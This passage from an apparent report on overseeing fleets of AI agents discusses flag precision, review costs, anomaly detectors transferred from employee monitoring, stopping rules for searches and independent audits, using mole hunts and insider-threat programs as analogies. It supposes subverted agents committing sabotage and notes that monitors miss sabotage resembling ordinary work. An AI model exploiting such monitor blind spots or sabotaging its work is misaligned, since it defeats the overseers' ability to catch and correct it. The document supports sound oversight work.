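For every flag, the overseer should record who reviewed it, how long the review took, what work stopped in the meantime and how the case ended, with "unresolved" as one possible outcome. Suppose that 1,000 flags in a month produce five confirmed cases, 900 cleared ones and 95 unresolved ones. Precision is 0.5% if all the unresolved cases were harmless and 10% if none were. Counting unresolved cases as successes could therefore overstate precision by a factor of 20.

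The costs can go in the same record. If each of the 1,000 flags takes five minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour, the reviews cost about $8,300. If reviewers also stop 30 honest agents, and each stop costs $1,000, the total is about $38,300, or $7,700 for each confirmed case. The overseer can compare the total with the damage the five confirmed cases could have done. Reviews account for less than a quarter of the total, so faster reviewing would save less than stopping fewer honest agents would.

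Average delays should include the slowest cases. Until 2026, the government reported average times for background investigations using only the fastest 90%. In the latest quarter, investigations for high-risk jobs averaged 67 days by that measure but 82 days across all cases, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days. The Performance Accountability Council now reports all cases, which makes its performance look worse but is more accurate. In a fleet of AI agents, the longest delays may fall on the honest agents with the most unusual jobs.

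### Detectors that learned from employees

An organisation that already monitors its employees may want to use the same software on its agents. Bipin Rimal tested whether this could work in 2026 by converting employees' activity logs and agents' logs into a common format. Three kinds of detector learned normal behaviour and flagged departures from it. One of them, trained on 329,000 days of individual employees' activity, kept 97% of its detection power on agents' logs. On a test of agents that use tools, a transferred detector did slightly better than one trained on the same kind of data as the test.

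These percentages measure how much performance the detectors kept when moved from employees to agents, not how good they were to begin with. A detector that barely worked on employees could keep 97% of its performance and still barely work on agents. *Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that a shortage of realistic training data has limited insider-threat detection in general.

Rimal concludes that blind spots carry over too, but one apparent blind spot came from the way the artificial test examples had been made. On those examples, the detectors had an accuracy score of about 0.52 at recognising agents misusing their tools, barely better than guessing. On 500 more realistic agent records, they scored between 0.81 and 0.94.

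Some blind spots will probably still transfer. A detector that looks for unusual behaviour will miss a traitor whose sabotage resembles ordinary work, whether the traitor is a person or an agent. The tool-misuse result is also a warning about planted cases, since unrealistic ones can make a monitor look much better or worse than it is. Even a detector that scored 0.90, the figure the National Research Council assumed for the polygraph, would not be accurate enough to justify accusing anyone.

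### When to end a hunt

People running a mole hunt can nearly always find a reason to continue. Angleton's went on until a member of his own staff suspected him. The overseer should therefore decide before starting a search what would end it.

One rule is to stop when another week of searching costs more than it is likely to save. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fleet contains a subverted agent that would do $1 million of damage. Each week of searching costs $20,000 and has a 50% chance of finding the agent if it exists:

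| Week | Chance that the agent exists, before searching | Expected saving from the week's search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | $50,000 |
| 2 | 5.3% | $26,300 |
| 3 | 2.7% | $13,500 |

If the search finds nothing in the first two weeks, a third week is not worth its cost. This calculation assumes that each week has a 50% chance of success, even after earlier weeks have failed. Repeating a failed search is much less likely to succeed, so the overseer should try a new method or stop sooner. If the possible damage were $10 million, the same rule would justify searching for five weeks.

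A different rule should apply when a real loss remains unexplained. The CIA knew that someone or something had exposed its Soviet sources, so it would have been wrong to stop looking for the cause just because several leads had failed. The overseer can reduce the effort but should keep the list of suspects, set a date for the next review and name a person responsible, so that the search does not stall as the CIA's search for Aldrich Ames did.

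The rules should also protect people and agents that an investigation has cleared. In 1951 the Truman administration lowered the standard of proof in its loyalty program from reasonable grounds to believe that an employee was disloyal to a reasonable doubt about the employee's loyalty. Boards then reopened cases they had already closed. John Service, a diplomat whom the State Department had cleared several times, lost his job that December, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that his dismissal was invalid. The rules should allow a case to be reopened because of new evidence, such as another leak, but not because of a lower standard of proof or a new theory about the old evidence.

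When a hunt ends, the final report should describe what the search covered and what it could have missed. A more careful report from the FBI's 1987 task force would have made it harder for officials in 1999 to feel sure that the mole was not one of their own.

### Who should run the audit

The monitoring team should not audit itself. It knows which attacks its monitor handles well, it may have tuned the monitor on the test cases, and its budget may depend on the results. It also decides which flags count as correct, so an honest mistake would appear in both the monitoring and the audit.

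The Defense Department office in charge of the insider-threat program was also responsible for checking that the hubs followed the rules. It set up a unit for this in 2017, but by February 2022 the unit had not started its assessments. The office had also failed to send the secretary of defense the required annual reports. The department's inspector general, rather than the office, found the 85 missing incidents. By July 2022, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Defense Logistics Agency hubs had submitted all 70 of theirs.

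DITMAC now assesses the department's insider-threat programs. This is better than no assessment, but DITMAC is part of the system it is assessing and would find it awkward to conclude that its own thresholds were at fault.

Martin and Mercer see a similar conflict of interest in AI, where technology companies fund or conduct much of the safety research themselves. They compare this with the period when tobacco companies sponsored most research on smoking and health. Companies have knowledge and access that outsiders lack, so their own tests are still useful. An outside auditor needs enough access to choose the sessions, plant the cases and read the original logs. Otherwise, the audit will cover only what the company chose to show.

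A smaller organisation could use its internal audit department, as long as the auditors report to the board or to an executive who runs neither the monitoring nor the agents. The teams that use the agents are also biased, because false alarms disrupt their work and they might welcome a finding that the monitor is useless. If the auditors use a language model to read logs, it should come from a different developer than the monitor's model, so the two are less likely to overlook the same things.

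An auditor also needs someone who can insist on changes. When DoD OIG recommended that several agencies review their past incidents, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Security Agency disagreed, and the Defense Health Agency did not reply. For a fleet of AI agents, the board could require a written answer to each recommendation by a fixed date and have the auditor repeat the tests that the program failed.
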